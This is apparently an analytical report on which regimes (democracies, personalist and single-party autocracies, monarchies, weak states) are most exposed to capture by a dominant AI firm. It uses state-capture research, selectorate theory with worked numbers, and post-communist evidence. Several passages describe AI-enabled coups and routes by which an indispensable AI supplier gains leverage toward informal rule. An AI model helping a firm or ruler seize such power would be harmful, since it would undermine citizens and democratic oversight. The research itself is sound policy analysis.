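# Which political regimes are most vulnerable to capture by a dominant AI firm

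## What state capture means and how the regimes are sorted

State capture means shaping a country's laws, policies and rules for private advantage by giving private benefits to the people who make them. Researchers at the World Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development introduced the term around 2000 to describe the conduct of business magnates in the former Soviet bloc, and others have since applied it to South Africa, Hungary, Brazil and many other countries. The captors in those cases grew rich on privatised state property, construction and public contracts. A developer of the most capable AI systems could one day hold a comparable or stronger position. It would be a dominant AI firm if it were so far ahead, or so embedded in the daily work of government, that the state could not easily replace it. Such a firm might steer public decisions while ministers, parliament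 and courts formally stayed in place. How easily it could do so would depend partly on the kind of state.

Suppose that one such firm supplies the software behind tax collection, border control and much of the military planning in four countries, and that it wants the same law in each, banning outside inspection of its systems and shutting out foreign rivals. In the first country, elections are competitive and private money may legally play a large part in campaigns and lawmaking. The firm hires lobbyists, funds campaigns and assembles a majority, but may have to start again after the next election. In the second, one ruler controls office, policy and spoils. The firm needs only the ruler's agreement, but the ruler can cancel the deal the next day and jail the chief executive. In the third, an organised party controls careers and the security forces, and may well have its own people inside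 the firm before the firm asks for anything. The fourth state can barely tax or police its own territory, and the firm may end up drafting the law itself because no ministry has the staff to do it. These are expectations, and the historical cases support some of them better than others.

### Capture, bribery and lobbying

Joel Hellman and Daniel Kaufmann led the original research at the two banks. Their submission to South Africa's commission of inquiry into state capture, *State Capture in Transition*, divides corruption into two kinds. Administrative corruption is a payment that changes how officials apply an existing rule, while state capture is a payment that shapes the rule itself. The distinction doesn't depend on the size of the bribe or the rank of the person who takes it. A driver who slips a police officer a banknote to avoid a fine and a conglomerate that pays a politician for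 an exemption both commit administrative corruption. An AI developer that paid an inspector to overlook a failed safety test would also be committing administrative corruption, but paying legislators to abolish the test would be state capture.

*State Capture Matters* (Kaufmann, 2024) distinguishes "takers" of the rules from "shapers". Most firms take the rules as they are, though some of them cheat. Captor firms shape the rules. Hellman and Kaufmann gave that name to companies they identified in a 1999 survey of managers in post-communist countries. They concluded that a captor firm often had the upper hand over officials, and sometimes over politicians too, unlike the helpless business squeezed by an official in the usual picture of corruption.

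Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann's *Seize the state, seize the day* (2000) distinguishes capture, where a firm pays to shape the rules, from influence, where it shapes them without paying anyone. In their data, the influential firms were mostly large incumbents with formal ties to the state, while the captors were newcomers that paid for advantages the incumbents had inherited. An AI firm could begin as a newcomer with money to spend and, once ministries ran on its systems, become an incumbent whose wishes officials anticipate.

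Some definitions of state capture are broad. The World Bank's *State Capture Analysis* counts any exercise of private power over policy, whether through control of resources, threats of violence or other influence. A narrower definition, which requires a private benefit to the people in charge, is more useful here because it separates that benefit from how much the government depends on the firm, and the two can vary independently. *State capture and development* (Dávid-Barrett, 2023) notes that the benefit need not be monetary or even explicit. A ruler who obtains a better surveillance system for use against rivals has received a private benefit, and so has a legislator who can expect a well-paid job later.

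Capture can also be legal. Hellman and Kaufmann originally defined it in terms of illicit gains, but they also argue that whoever has captured the rules can decide what the rules forbid. They give lobbying, campaign finance and financial regulation as examples of this "legal corruption". Kaufmann and Vicente's model in *Legal Corruption* (2011) has three possible outcomes. If the political elite faces no real accountability, it doesn't bother to hide corruption, which takes illegal forms. If the elite has to spend something on deceiving the population, corruption takes legal forms. If nobody can deceive the population, there is no corruption. A low number of bribery convictions is therefore weak evidence that a democracy is free of capture, which is one reason Kaufmann went on to build a separate State Capture Index.

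If capture can be legal, it is hard to tell from ordinary lobbying. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues call regulation captured only if the outcome goes against the public interest and industry influence produced it through an identifiable mechanism. Companies know things that regulators need to know, and some industry participation is both desirable and inevitable. A law that pleases an AI firm is therefore not enough to show capture. Dávid-Barrett sets a similar standard for state capture, following critics who object to inferring that whoever gains from a policy must have arranged it.

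This test is weak because it relies on the phrase "public interest", which people interpret differently. When Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in early 2024, the experts named 14 different goals that AI regulation should serve, from preventing harm to national competitiveness. Two honest observers could therefore agree on everything a firm had done and still disagree about whether it was capture. It is safer to start from conduct (who gave what to whom, and which rule changed afterwards) and assess the harm separately.

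### From a captured regulator to informal rule

Regulatory capture, in which an industry turns the rules that govern it to its own advantage, is an older and narrower idea than state capture. It goes back to the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. Stigler started from the fact that the state has a power that even its mightiest citizens lack, the power to coerce. An industry can ask the state to use that power in four ways: to subsidize it, to set up barriers against new competitors, to hold back substitutes or promote complementary products, or to fix prices.

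Stigler thought that most industries would prefer barriers to entry over subsidies, since a subsidy would soon attract new entrants who would share it. His best example is the railways, which were losing short-haul freight to trucks in the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to a 7,000-pound load if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one.

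Later readers have found the thesis too sweeping, and an anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among its faults. The economist Sam Peltzman has offered a milder version. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he accepts that some rules do good on balance but adds that they can still protect incumbents. For example, large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a medicine safe far more easily than small ones. A dominant AI firm might welcome expensive safety rules for the same reason. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed mostly worried instead that industry would obtain weak rules or none.

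State capture extends beyond control of a single regulator. Dávid-Barrett includes the power to rewrite constitutions, fill key posts, hand out public money and set the conditions under which the media and watchdogs work. She distinguishes three layers: the making of policy, its implementation, and the institutions that hold people to account, such as courts, auditors and the press. A firm might control policymaking in a single field, such as the rules on data centres, and leave the rest of the state working fairly well.

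Informal rule, the far end of this scale, means that a firm decides major public questions while the formal government stays in place. It is hard to see how that could last unless the firm had reached into all three layers. Informal rule differs from open government by a company. The British East India Company, which *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) cites as a precedent for corporate power, had its own army and collected taxes. A firm that ruled informally would not need to do either, because the state would still maintain an army and collect taxes.

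*State capture* (2014) reports that the researchers who coined the term warned against judging the extent of capture by the number of firms involved, since one powerful monopoly could capture more of a state than many smaller companies competing for the same officials. A dominant AI firm would be closer to the monopoly.

### Absorption

The opposite outcome is absorption, in which the state takes control of the firm by ownership, appointment, coercion or law. From outside, absorption can look much like capture, because in both cases company executives and senior officials are close, contracts always go to the same firm, and critics complain of collusion. Ismail (2025), reviewing how researchers now use the term state capture, describes it as close collusion between the state, usually the executive branch, and a narrow elite outside it. That description doesn't specify who is in charge. The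 two outcomes can be distinguished by which side gets its way when the firm and the state want different things.

Capture and absorption can also mix, as they did in Russia. *Confronting the Challenge of State Capture in Transition Economies*, by Hellman and Kaufmann, opens with a remark that Vladimir Putin, the new president, made to the country's business leaders in July 2000: "you have yourselves formed this very state". The magnates had captured the privatisation of state property in the 1990s. According to Dávid-Barrett, Putin left the spoils in place but took control of who received them. After 2000, a favoured magnate still profited from slanted rules, which is capture, but could lose everything by displeasing the president, which is absorption.

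Full state ownership does not rule out capture either. Hellman and Kaufmann warn that powerful state-owned companies can use their closeness to officials to write rules in their own interest.

Many recent writers would describe Putin himself as a captor. Kaufmann describes how the literature came to count political leaders and parties as captors, and Dávid-Barrett speaks of "politics-led" capture in Hungary under Viktor Orbán. That usage makes sense in the study of corruption, where the public loses either way, but it would obscure whether a firm or a politician rules, which is the question here. In this report, a captor is therefore always a firm, and a politician who takes control of a firm has absorbed it.

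### Four kinds of state

A lobbying-heavy democracy is a state with competitive elections in which private money may legally play a large part in campaigns and lawmaking. The standard scheme for sorting dictatorships comes from the political scientist Barbara Geddes, whose *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?* (1999) divides them by who controls access to office and policy. In a military regime, a group of officers decides who will rule. In a single-party regime, a party controls officials' careers, distributes benefits to supporters and has some power over the leader, at least part of the time. In a personalist regime, access to office and its benefits depends on the discretion of one person. That person may be a military officer or have founded a party, but neither the army nor the party can decide anything against the ruler's will. Juan Perón's Argentina had a ruling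 party but still counts as personalist, because Perón kept a near monopoly over policy and appointments.

Personalist autocracies and single-party states matter most for the comparison, and single-party states tend to last longer. Among regimes that had ended by 1998, Geddes found that personalist ones lasted about 15 years on average, single-party ones almost 23, and military ones about 9. Only four of 51 personalist regimes survived for more than a short time after the ruler died or was ousted. The figures are old and cover regimes rather than business deals, but they suggest that a company's understanding with a dictator depends on one person's health and hold on office.

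Governments do not always fit these categories. Geddes put Suharto's Indonesia in an intermediate category because the army kept some autonomy. She left monarchies out of the 1999 data, so it does not cover the Gulf states that now finance AI firms. In a ruling family, as under a personalist ruler, few people make the decisions, but the family can outlive any one of its members, as a party can.

Geddes, Wright and Frantz later restated the principle behind the scheme in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014). They define a regime by the formal and informal rules that determine who belongs to the small group that makes the most important decisions. They include informal rules because many autocracies keep democratic institutions as a façade. They write about dictators, generals and parties, but their reasoning also gives a precise meaning to informal rule by a firm. If a company's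 executives joined this small group and the other members could not overrule them, the regime would have changed even with the constitution intact.

A weak state is one that cannot reliably tax, police or administer its own territory. This label describes a state's capacity, while the other three describe who holds power. Singh and Reuel quote the political scientist Robert Rotberg's measure of capacity, the effective delivery of the most crucial public goods, and a country can score badly on it under an elected parliament, a personal dictator or a ruling party. Capacity also varies by task. A government that collects its taxes and guards its borders well may employ nobody who can examine an advanced AI model.

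### Four questions for every case

The same four questions apply to each of the historical and current cases.

1. How many people must the firm win over? The number that counts is of those whose consent it really needs, which may be far smaller than the number who formally vote on a law.
2. How long does a bargain last? A statute or a long contract can outlive the politicians who granted it, while a ruler's verbal promise may not survive a change of mood.
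3. Can the state seize or replace the firm? Police can occupy an office in an afternoon. Running what the firm ran, or finding another supplier, may take years.
4. Who can undo the arrangement? It might be voters, a court, a rival faction, a successor or a foreign government, and in some states it is only the person who made the bargain.

The easier it is for a firm to win a state's consent, the easier it often is for the state to withdraw it. If one ruler decides everything, the firm has few people to persuade, but nobody can stop that ruler from confiscating its property. The firm has to persuade many more people where courts and legislatures divide power, but the courts protect its property once it has succeeded. A regime is most exposed when consent is easy to obtain and the state has no good way to withdraw it, and it is not obvious in advance which of the four kinds of state meets both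 conditions.

No AI firm has yet ruled a state informally, so the evidence comes from comparisons with oligarchs, presidential cronies, plantation companies and electronics conglomerates, and from the first years of dealings between governments and AI developers. Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 did not think American AI policy had reached even the lesser stage of regulatory capture, though many disliked how much influence the industry had. Singh and Reuel cite Coroado, who doubts that big technology companies will ever replace states, because those with economic power do not necessarily seek political power and economic power cannot substitute for it. Coroado nonetheless allows that such companies may capture states, subdue them or at times ignore them, which would be enough for informal rule.

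## Selectorate theory and a firm in the ruling coalition

How many people a firm must win over depends on how many people keep the government in power. The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow built selectorate theory, a general theory of politics, on that number. In their account, every leader wants to stay in office and does so by rewarding the people who could bring in someone else. They use the theory to work out how large the rewards must be, what form they should take, and how easily a rival could win those people over. They did not write about AI companies, but one can add a firm to their model as one more supporter. The result depends on whether a rival leader could govern without the firm.

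### Who keeps a leader in power

The selectorate (S) is everyone with a formal role in choosing the leader. The winning coalition (W) is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) gives examples of both. When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate consisted of 197 barons and the pope. In Saddam Hussein's Iraq, every adult could vote, but Hussein's power depended on the Republican Guard and a clan of close relatives. Bill Clinton's winning coalition in 1992 was between 38 and 43 percent of American voters.

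A leader can reward supporters with private or public goods. Private goods, such as monopolies, bribes and protection from the law, go only to chosen people. Public goods, such as national security or public health, benefit everyone. The choice depends on the size of the coalition the leader needs, which *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) illustrates with an example. In the example, a leader has $1,000, which would buy a public good worth $20 to each citizen. If the leader needs ten supporters, each would prefer $100 in private goods, but if the leader needs a hundred, each could get only $10 and would prefer the public good.

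The size of the selectorate (S) also matters, because it affects a defector's chance of a place in the next winning coalition. A challenger can promise the whole budget to those who help overthrow the leader, but cannot credibly promise to keep them on afterwards. Once in office, the new leader will learn which members of the selectorate are the most reliable supporters and will give them the places. A defector can't know in advance whether they will get one, and their chance is W/S, where W is the size of the winning coalition. In the Soviet Union nearly any citizen had some tiny chance of rising to prominence, so the ruling elite could easily replace a disloyal member. Where W is small and S is large, supporters have a great deal to lose and little chance of regaining it, so the leader can spend little to keep them.

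Leaders and their supporters therefore want different constitutions. According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a leader who cared only about staying in office would choose rigged elections with universal suffrage, which combine a small coalition with a large selectorate. Coalition members would do better in a monarchy, a junta or a real democracy, where they are harder to replace. An ordinary AI company in the coalition would have the same preference.

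### A worked example

This illustration uses hypothetical numbers and leaves out two parts of the full model, public goods and personal sympathies between leaders and supporters. In each period, a leader has a budget of R and divides m of it equally among W supporters. A supporter who stays loyal gets m/W every period. A supporter who defects gets R/W once, because the challenger promises the whole budget, and from then on has only a W/S chance of receiving m/W.

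How these compare depends on how much people care about the future. Let d be the discount factor, the value today of one unit received next period. Then k = d/(1 − d) is the value today of one unit in every later period. The leader has to make staying worth at least as much as defecting:

(m/W)(1 + k) = R/W + k(W/S)(m/W)

Solving for m gives

m = R / (1 + k(1 − W/S))

With a budget of 100, a discount factor of 0.5 (so that k is 1) and a selectorate of 10,000, the formula gives these results for three sizes of coalition:

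| Supporters needed (W) | Total paid to them (m) | Paid to each | Left for the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 67 | 0.013 | 33 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 10 | 50 | 5.0 | 50 |

The leader who needs half the selectorate, as in a democracy, pays a third more in total than the autocrat who needs a hundred people, yet each supporter gets almost nothing. In the full model, that leader would turn to public goods. The autocrat makes each of the hundred supporters comfortable and still keeps half the budget, which Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest could serve as a reserve for buying loyalty in a crisis. If supporters are more patient and d rises to 0.9, the autocrat can keep the same hundred people loyal for about 10, because they value the guaranteed future income more than the challenger's one-time payment.

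### A supporter no challenger can do without

Suppose that one of the hundred supporters is a dominant AI firm, and that no challenger could govern without its systems. The firm's chance of a place under the next ruler is then 1, not W/S. A supporter whose chance of a place is p stays loyal for a payment of (R/W) / (1 + k(1 − p)). The ruler must pay 0.50 to an ordinary member of the hundred, whose chance is one in a hundred, because the fear of exclusion halves the payment needed. The firm does not face exclusion, so the ruler must pay it 1.00.

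Paying one supporter double would raise the ruler's total bill only from about 50 to about 51. A bigger problem is the model's simplifying assumption that all supporters carry equal weight and receive equal amounts. A firm that nobody can replace has no reason to accept an equal share. It could hold out for most of what the ruler has left after paying the others. On these figures, that remainder is about 50 in the autocracy, with its coalition of a hundred, but only about 33 with a coalition of 5,000.

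The firm might not want its share of the ruler's surplus in cash. Private goods in selectorate theory include state-granted monopolies, so the firm and the ruler could end up bargaining over legislation instead.

A ruler who does not want to pay the firm in full could seize it or build a rival. Seizure works only if the systems keep running under new management, which depends on whether the engineers stay and whether the state holds the models and the computers. If the state already holds both and has people who can operate them, the firm is not indispensable.

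A rival supplier reduces what the ruler must pay to secure a firm's support, even without a price war. With two equally good firms, each has a one-in-two chance of a place in the next ruler's coalition, and the payment that secures either one falls from 1.00 to 0.67. A state-owned substitute of middling quality could also be worth its cost, even if the ruler prefers the firm's product. It only has to be good enough for a challenger to manage with, because the firm could then no longer count on keeping its place after a coup.

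The firm's systems might also replace some of the other supporters. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) and Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* both warn that AI capable of doing the work of soldiers and officials could free a dictator from depending on other people. In the example, cutting the coalition from a hundred to ten saves the autocrat almost nothing, because total spending was already close to its minimum, but each of the ten who remain becomes ten times richer. The leader of a large coalition has more to gain. Going from 5,000 supporters to a hundred raises the leader's own share from 33 to 50 and removes most of the reason to provide public goods.

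Whether the firm also gains depends on who controls the systems after delivery. If the ruler controls them and needs nothing more from the firm, the firm has helped make itself dispensable, along with the ruler's other supporters. If the systems depend on the firm's updates and data centres, the firm gains the leverage that the dismissed supporters had. In a coalition of ten, even an equal share for the firm would then cost the ruler a tenth of the whole budget.

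Some rulers would want such systems more than others. Smith (2022) reports the theory's prediction that leaders who mainly fear a coup shrink their coalitions, while those who mainly fear a mass uprising widen them. A ruler who mainly fears a coup therefore has good reason to replace military officers with software, and may notice only later that the supplier has become harder to dismiss than the officers were.

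### How well the theory has held up

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003) tested selectorate theory on cross-country data and reported that larger coalitions went with more public spending, better health and faster growth. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found a serious statistical error in those tests. Coalition size is closely correlated with democracy, so showing that it has an effect of its own requires controlling for democracy. The book instead controlled for the part of democracy that coalition size could not explain. That procedure attributes everything the two have in common to coalition size, and it gives the same estimate for coalition size as leaving democracy out.

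When Clarke and Stone added democracy back into the regressions, 33 of the 70 published results lost statistical significance or changed sign. The estimated effect on government spending went from positive to negative. The book had attributed about 13 extra years of life expectancy to the largest coalitions, a figure Clarke and Stone judged more than four times too large.

In *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008) accepted the criticism of their method and ran new tests without that method. In the new tests, coalition size had the predicted effect on 28 of 31 public and private goods, and these effects were statistically significant. In *A new indicator of coalition size*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) built a better measure from the indicators of V-Dem, a large research project on democracy. Across 30 measures of government policy, it generally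 did better than eight standard measures of regime type, both among autocracies and among democracies.

The link between coalition size and what governments provide therefore looks better supported than it did after Clarke and Stone's article, though disputes about measurement continue. The loyalty mechanism, on which the firm's bargaining power depends, has much weaker support. In the original data, W took only five values and S only three, and Clarke and Stone found a correlation of 0.99 between W and W/S. Researchers therefore could not tell from these data whether small coalitions behave differently because they are small or because their members fear exclusion. None of the tests measured whether an irreplaceable supporter extracts more from a ruler.

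Mary Gallagher and Jonathan Hanson doubt that the theory suits dictatorships at all. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* calls it "a blunt instrument" for understanding authoritarian rule, partly because the selectorate and the winning coalition are hard to identify where no working institutions govern the transfer of power. In the 2002 article by the theory's creators, the selectorate of a single-party state consists of people with positions such as party membership, but in their 2001 article the Soviet selectorate is close to the entire electorate, a difference of many millions of people. The discrepancy matters little here, because a coalition of a few hundred senior officials is a tiny fraction of either group, but it makes precise predictions about any one country impossible.

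Gallagher and Hanson (2013) raise the more damaging objection in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*. They argue that if small coalitions always preferred private goods, every communist state should resemble North Korea. The book gives China, Vietnam and North Korea identical values of W and S for almost the whole period, yet the first two grew rapidly after their reforms while North Korea stayed poor. South Korea and Taiwan also grew very fast under narrow ruling groups. Gallagher and Hanson argue that the coalition's membership matters as well as its size. Deng Xiaoping gradually filled China's ruling coalition with provincial officials and others who profited from reform, without enlarging it.

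So the number of people a firm must win over is, by itself, a poor guide to how hard it will be to gain influence. Ten people who distrust private companies may be harder to win over than a thousand who hope to work for one.

Gallagher and Hanson also point out that the original model ignored the danger of revolt by people outside the selectorate. Chinese state enterprises laid off more than 30 million workers between 1997 and 2001, and the government responded to the protests by compensating many strikers and arresting their leaders. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith have since added revolution to the model. In their version, however, the supply of public goods that raise living standards rises and falls with the supply of those that make protest easier, so Gallagher and Hanson argue that it still can't explain a government that supplies schools and roads while suppressing dissent. An AI firm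 that threw millions out of work could become a liability to a ruler even if few people had a formal say in choosing that ruler.

### Why rulers fear strong allies

The political scientist Milan Svolik also focuses on the small circle around the dictator, but sees it as more of a threat to him. In the basic selectorate model, incumbents never fall, because they can always match the challenger's offer. In reality many do fall, mostly to their own associates. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Svolik examines 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008 and for whom the cause is clear. Insiders removed 205 of them, and popular uprisings removed only 32.

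Svolik explains this by two features of dictatorship that the selectorate formula leaves out: no independent authority can enforce an agreement between the ruler and the allies, and violence is always available to settle a dispute. Only the allies' threat of a coup stops a dictator from taking their share. Svolik (2009) models this contest in *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* and finds two kinds of outcome. In a contested dictatorship, the allies can still threaten the ruler and so keep some hold on what they were promised. In an established one, the ruler has gathered so much power that the allies can no longer credibly threaten a coup. Stalin's rule was contested before the purges of the 1930s and established after them.

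Under a contested dictator, a firm that generals and ministers also rely on has allies with reason to resist its seizure. An established dictator can take the firm's property without anyone's consent, so the firm's only protection would be whatever its technical knowledge gave it.

The closest parallel in Svolik's book to an indispensable AI firm is the army. A regime that needs soldiers to suppress its opponents gives them the means to act against the regime, and armies in that position demand money, independence and influence over policy. After the Honduran military brought Ramón Villeda Morales to power in the 1950s, it won complete autonomy over its own budget and leadership. Other rulers acted early to limit this danger. Tunisia's Zine El Abidine Ben Ali kept the army small and short of equipment, and Iraq's Baath Party got rid of its military accomplices as soon as it took power in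 1968.

In the selectorate formula, the firm is already indispensable and the ruler responds to that. Svolik's cases suggest that rulers try to prevent such dependence. A careful dictator would split contracts between suppliers, demand copies of the models, or accept worse software to avoid depending on one company. The firm's best chance is with a government that became dependent before anyone noticed, or one facing a threat so severe that it has no choice. Svolik observes that some regimes face opponents only the army can defeat, so they may be unable to avoid depending on soldiers. A government that believed it would lose a war without a particular company's AI would be in much the same position.

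### Predictions for each regime

A personalist autocracy should produce the most extreme results, because the ruler has a large surplus to bargain with. As long as the ruler can replace the firm, the ruler sets the terms and the firm will stay loyal for little in return. Once the firm becomes irreplaceable, it can demand a great deal, but the ruler's incentive to seize it grows by the same amount. Capture and absorption are both likely, and which one happens depends mainly on whether the ruler's own people could run the firm's systems.

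W/S is also tiny in a single-party state, so the loyalty discount is just as steep. Unlike a lone ruler, the party has a large supply of trained substitutes, which makes it more likely to absorb the firm. But a bargain with a party may last longer. Magaloni argues in *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* that ruling parties make a dictator's promises to share power more credible over time. Svolik adds that committees and politburos help allies notice when a leader is breaking such promises, though the allies can act only if power is evenly balanced. In China, the rules of collective leadership bound Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao but not Mao or Deng. A firm might therefore do better under a party whose leaders check one another, provided it has protectors in more than one faction.

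Monarchies run by a family combine a small coalition with a small selectorate. Harvard Growth Lab's *#DevTalks*, a talk on the theory by its authors, describes the Saudi royal family as the group with a say. Supporters from such a small pool are hard to replace, so they are expensive. If the selectorate in the worked example shrinks from 10,000 to 200 while the coalition stays at 100, the total bill rises from 50 to 67. Such leaders need money, and *The Logic of Political Survival* concludes that they are the most willing to make policy concessions in exchange for foreign aid. A firm could take the donor's place. The argument applies much better to a poor kingdom than to a rich one, since a ruler with ample oil revenue can pay the family without making such concessions.

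The same reasoning covers weak states whose leaders depend on a handful of chiefs or commanders. The theory has no separate term for the ability to tax or police, but it does include the budget, R, much of which the firm may supply in a weak state. Suppose the firm provides half of the 100 in the worked example and can take that half to a challenger. The ruler then has 50 left and needs slightly more than 50 to hold a coalition of a hundred. The firm effectively decides who governs, even if its technology is ordinary, which makes this the theory's clearest route to informal rule.

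Democracies are harder to capture because no company can pay half the voters enough to matter, and a leader who favours a company at voters' expense risks losing the next election. But a firm that has won influence in a democracy is safer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues put a democratic defector's risk of exclusion at about one-half, with virtually no danger to life, so a company can back the opposition openly and survive if the opposition loses. They also expect secure property rights and the rule of law wherever leaders need large coalitions.

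The real coalition in a democracy can also be much smaller than the electorate. In many Indian constituencies, they note, a local patron could deliver a whole block of votes, so party leaders had to satisfy a few patrons rather than many voters. The political machines of Boss Tweed's New York and Mayor Daley's Chicago worked the same way. If a few donors, party officials or owners of media platforms can deliver votes on that scale, a firm can direct its money at them, and the large electorate gives far less protection than the formula suggests.

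## Post-communist states in the 1990s and the partial-reform trap

The twenty-seven countries that emerged from the former Soviet bloc after 1989 started with much the same economic system, in which the state owned nearly everything and set most prices. Within a few years their governments ranged from Poland's shifting coalitions to one-man rule in Uzbekistan. This makes them an unusually good test of the prediction that firms find it harder to capture a state whose leaders depend on many supporters. The prediction held fairly well, although some of the region's harshest dictatorships also had very little capture.

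### Why the winners stopped reform

Most researchers had expected opposition to market reform to come from the people it hurt. A government moving to a market economy has to close factories, cut subsidies and let prices rise long before living standards improve, so incomes should follow a J-curve, falling before they rise. Workers and pensioners might vote the reformers out while incomes were down. The usual advice was therefore to shield the government from voters until enough people had gained from reform to defend it.

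*Winners Take All* (Hellman 1998) argues that this advice guarded against the wrong people, because the most effective opponents of further reform were those the first reforms had already made rich. They earned rents, meaning income above what a competitive market would pay, from gaps between the reformed and unreformed parts of the economy. Some governments freed foreign trade before domestic prices, so managers of state enterprises could buy oil at the subsidised price and sell it abroad at the world price. Other managers took cheap state credit meant to keep factories running and lent it out at high interest. Where the government had freed prices but new firms still could not enter the market, an old monopoly could set its prices without competition.

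These people wanted reform to begin and then to stop. In Hellman's model, they oppose further steps as long as the rents they would lose exceed their share of the general improvement. In an invented example, an oil trader earns $90 million a year from the price gap, and closing it would add $1 billion a year to national income. The trader would benefit from closing the gap only by receiving more than 9 percent of that increase, which few businesses could expect. Everyone else together would gain far more than the trader would lose, but the gain would be spread over millions of people who have little reason to organise.

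The winners could block further reform without winning an election. Reform consists of many separate decisions on matters such as banking, competition and bankruptcy. Most of these fall between elections, and a small, rich group can concentrate on the few that threaten it. Bankers fought measures to bring down inflation, and managers who had become owners blocked rules that would have protected other shareholders. Hellman called the result a "partial reform equilibrium". Everyone else is trapped in it because the people with the most power to complete the reform profit from stopping it partway.

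### The evidence from reform and elections

Hellman left out the countries affected by war and sorted the rest into four groups by how far they had freed prices, trade and private business. The rise in inequality below is the increase in the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality.

| Reform group | Output in 1994 as a share of 1989 | Rise in inequality, 1987–88 to 1993–94 | Average changes of chief executive to 1995 |
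|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 83% | 18% | just over 3.5 |
| High intermediate | 65% | 43% | just over 3.5 |
| Low intermediate | 57% | 53% | no more than 1 |
| Slow | 72% | 30% | no more than 1 |

The boldest reformers lost the least output, although the J-curve implied that they would suffer the deepest slump. Partial reformers lost more than the countries that had barely started. In Russia, which was in the low intermediate reform group, inequality doubled and the richest fifth of the population increased its share of income by 20 percentage points.

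The last column contradicts the advice to shield governments from voters. Poland had seven prime ministers between 1990 and 1997 and became one of the most celebrated reformers, while leaders who faced little danger of losing office tended to reform partially or late. Voters threw out reform governments in six of the eleven countries in the top two groups, but the new governments reversed little. By the end of 1994, the World Bank's liberalisation scores had fallen only in Bulgaria and Slovakia, and only slightly.

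Reform also went further in countries with stronger political rights (a correlation of 0.78) and broader coalition governments (0.72). A firm seeking a favour from a broader coalition has to win over more people, since each additional party in the cabinet must either agree to the favour or demand a share of it.

Hellman says the turnover figures can't establish a causal link. He also had no direct measure of the winners' power, so he used political openness instead. Geography and history might explain part of the pattern, because they could have held back both democracy and markets. Havrylyshyn and Odling-Smee (2000), in *Political Economy of Stalled Reforms*, mention the landlocked position of much of Central Asia and the Caucasus, the excess of heavy industry in the western ex-Soviet republics, and civil conflicts. They argue that such handicaps matter less over time, and that powerful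 vested interests still obstructed reform a decade after the Berlin Wall fell.

Slantchev (2005), in *The Political Economy of Simultaneous Transitions*, tested Hellman's account against the J-curve in 25 countries, using data up to 1999 and controlling for war, foreign investment, trade with the European Union and income before the transition. For an otherwise typical country, the model predicted inflation of about 55 percent under democracy and more than 110 percent under authoritarian rule. It predicted that income per head would fall by just under 24 percent under democracy and about 32 percent under authoritarian rule. High unemployment was associated with lower inflation and better growth, whereas it should have endangered reform if the losers from reform were the main threat to it.

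Contrary to Hellman's argument, governments that lasted longer did somewhat better, mainly in the non-democracies. Slantchev also left out the winners' influence, which he thought nearly impossible to measure across countries. The test therefore gives good support to the claim that democracies handled the transition better, but much less to Hellman's explanation of why.

In *Political Liberalization and State Capture by Business Interests*, Bourguignon, Lefebvre and Platteau (2025) present a theoretical model in which the risk of capture by a united business sector first rises with the number of candidates for office, then falls and finally disappears. They conclude that a country should postpone political liberalisation until its economic transformation is well under way. That advice is hard to reconcile with Hellman's figures, in which the governments best protected from voters reformed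 least. The finding about the number of candidates is easier to accept. A country with two or three serious candidates, all short of money, may be easier to buy than one with no elections or one with many contenders.

### Asking the firms

The 1998 article inferred the winners' power from what happened to reform. In the summer of 1999, the World Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development asked firms directly, interviewing managers of nearly 4,000 firms in 22 countries face to face. Because few managers will admit to bribing a legislator, the interviewers asked about "firms in your line of business", which let managers describe the practice without confessing to it (Hellman, Jones and colleagues, *Measuring Governance, Corruption, and State Capture*, 2000).

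In *Intervention, corruption and capture*, Hellman and Schankerman (2000) used the answers to measure the spread and concentration of capture. Spread is the share of all firms that said the sale of laws or presidential decrees had significantly affected their business. Concentration is one minus the share of those affected firms that were captors themselves. If 60 of 200 firms are affected and 12 of the 60 pay for rules, the spread is 0.30 and the concentration is 1 − 12/60, or 0.80. High concentration means that a few firms buy the rules and many others are affected by them.

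The two measures rose together across countries. Hellman and Schankerman treat this as a finding about politics, but it may partly result from how the measures are calculated. If the same 12 captors operated in a country where only 24 firms felt the effects, the concentration would drop to 0.50.

Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann (2001) give a broader index in *Capture al Estado, capture al día*, the Spanish version of *Seize the state, seize the day*. The index averages the share of firms significantly affected by each of six practices: the sale of parliamentary votes, presidential decrees, criminal verdicts and commercial court rulings; the misuse of central bank funds; and illicit payments to parties. The average was 41 percent in Azerbaijan, 37 in Moldova, 32 in both Russia and Ukraine, and 30 in Latvia. It was 7 percent in Hungary and Slovenia, 8 in Belarus and 6 in Uzbekistan.

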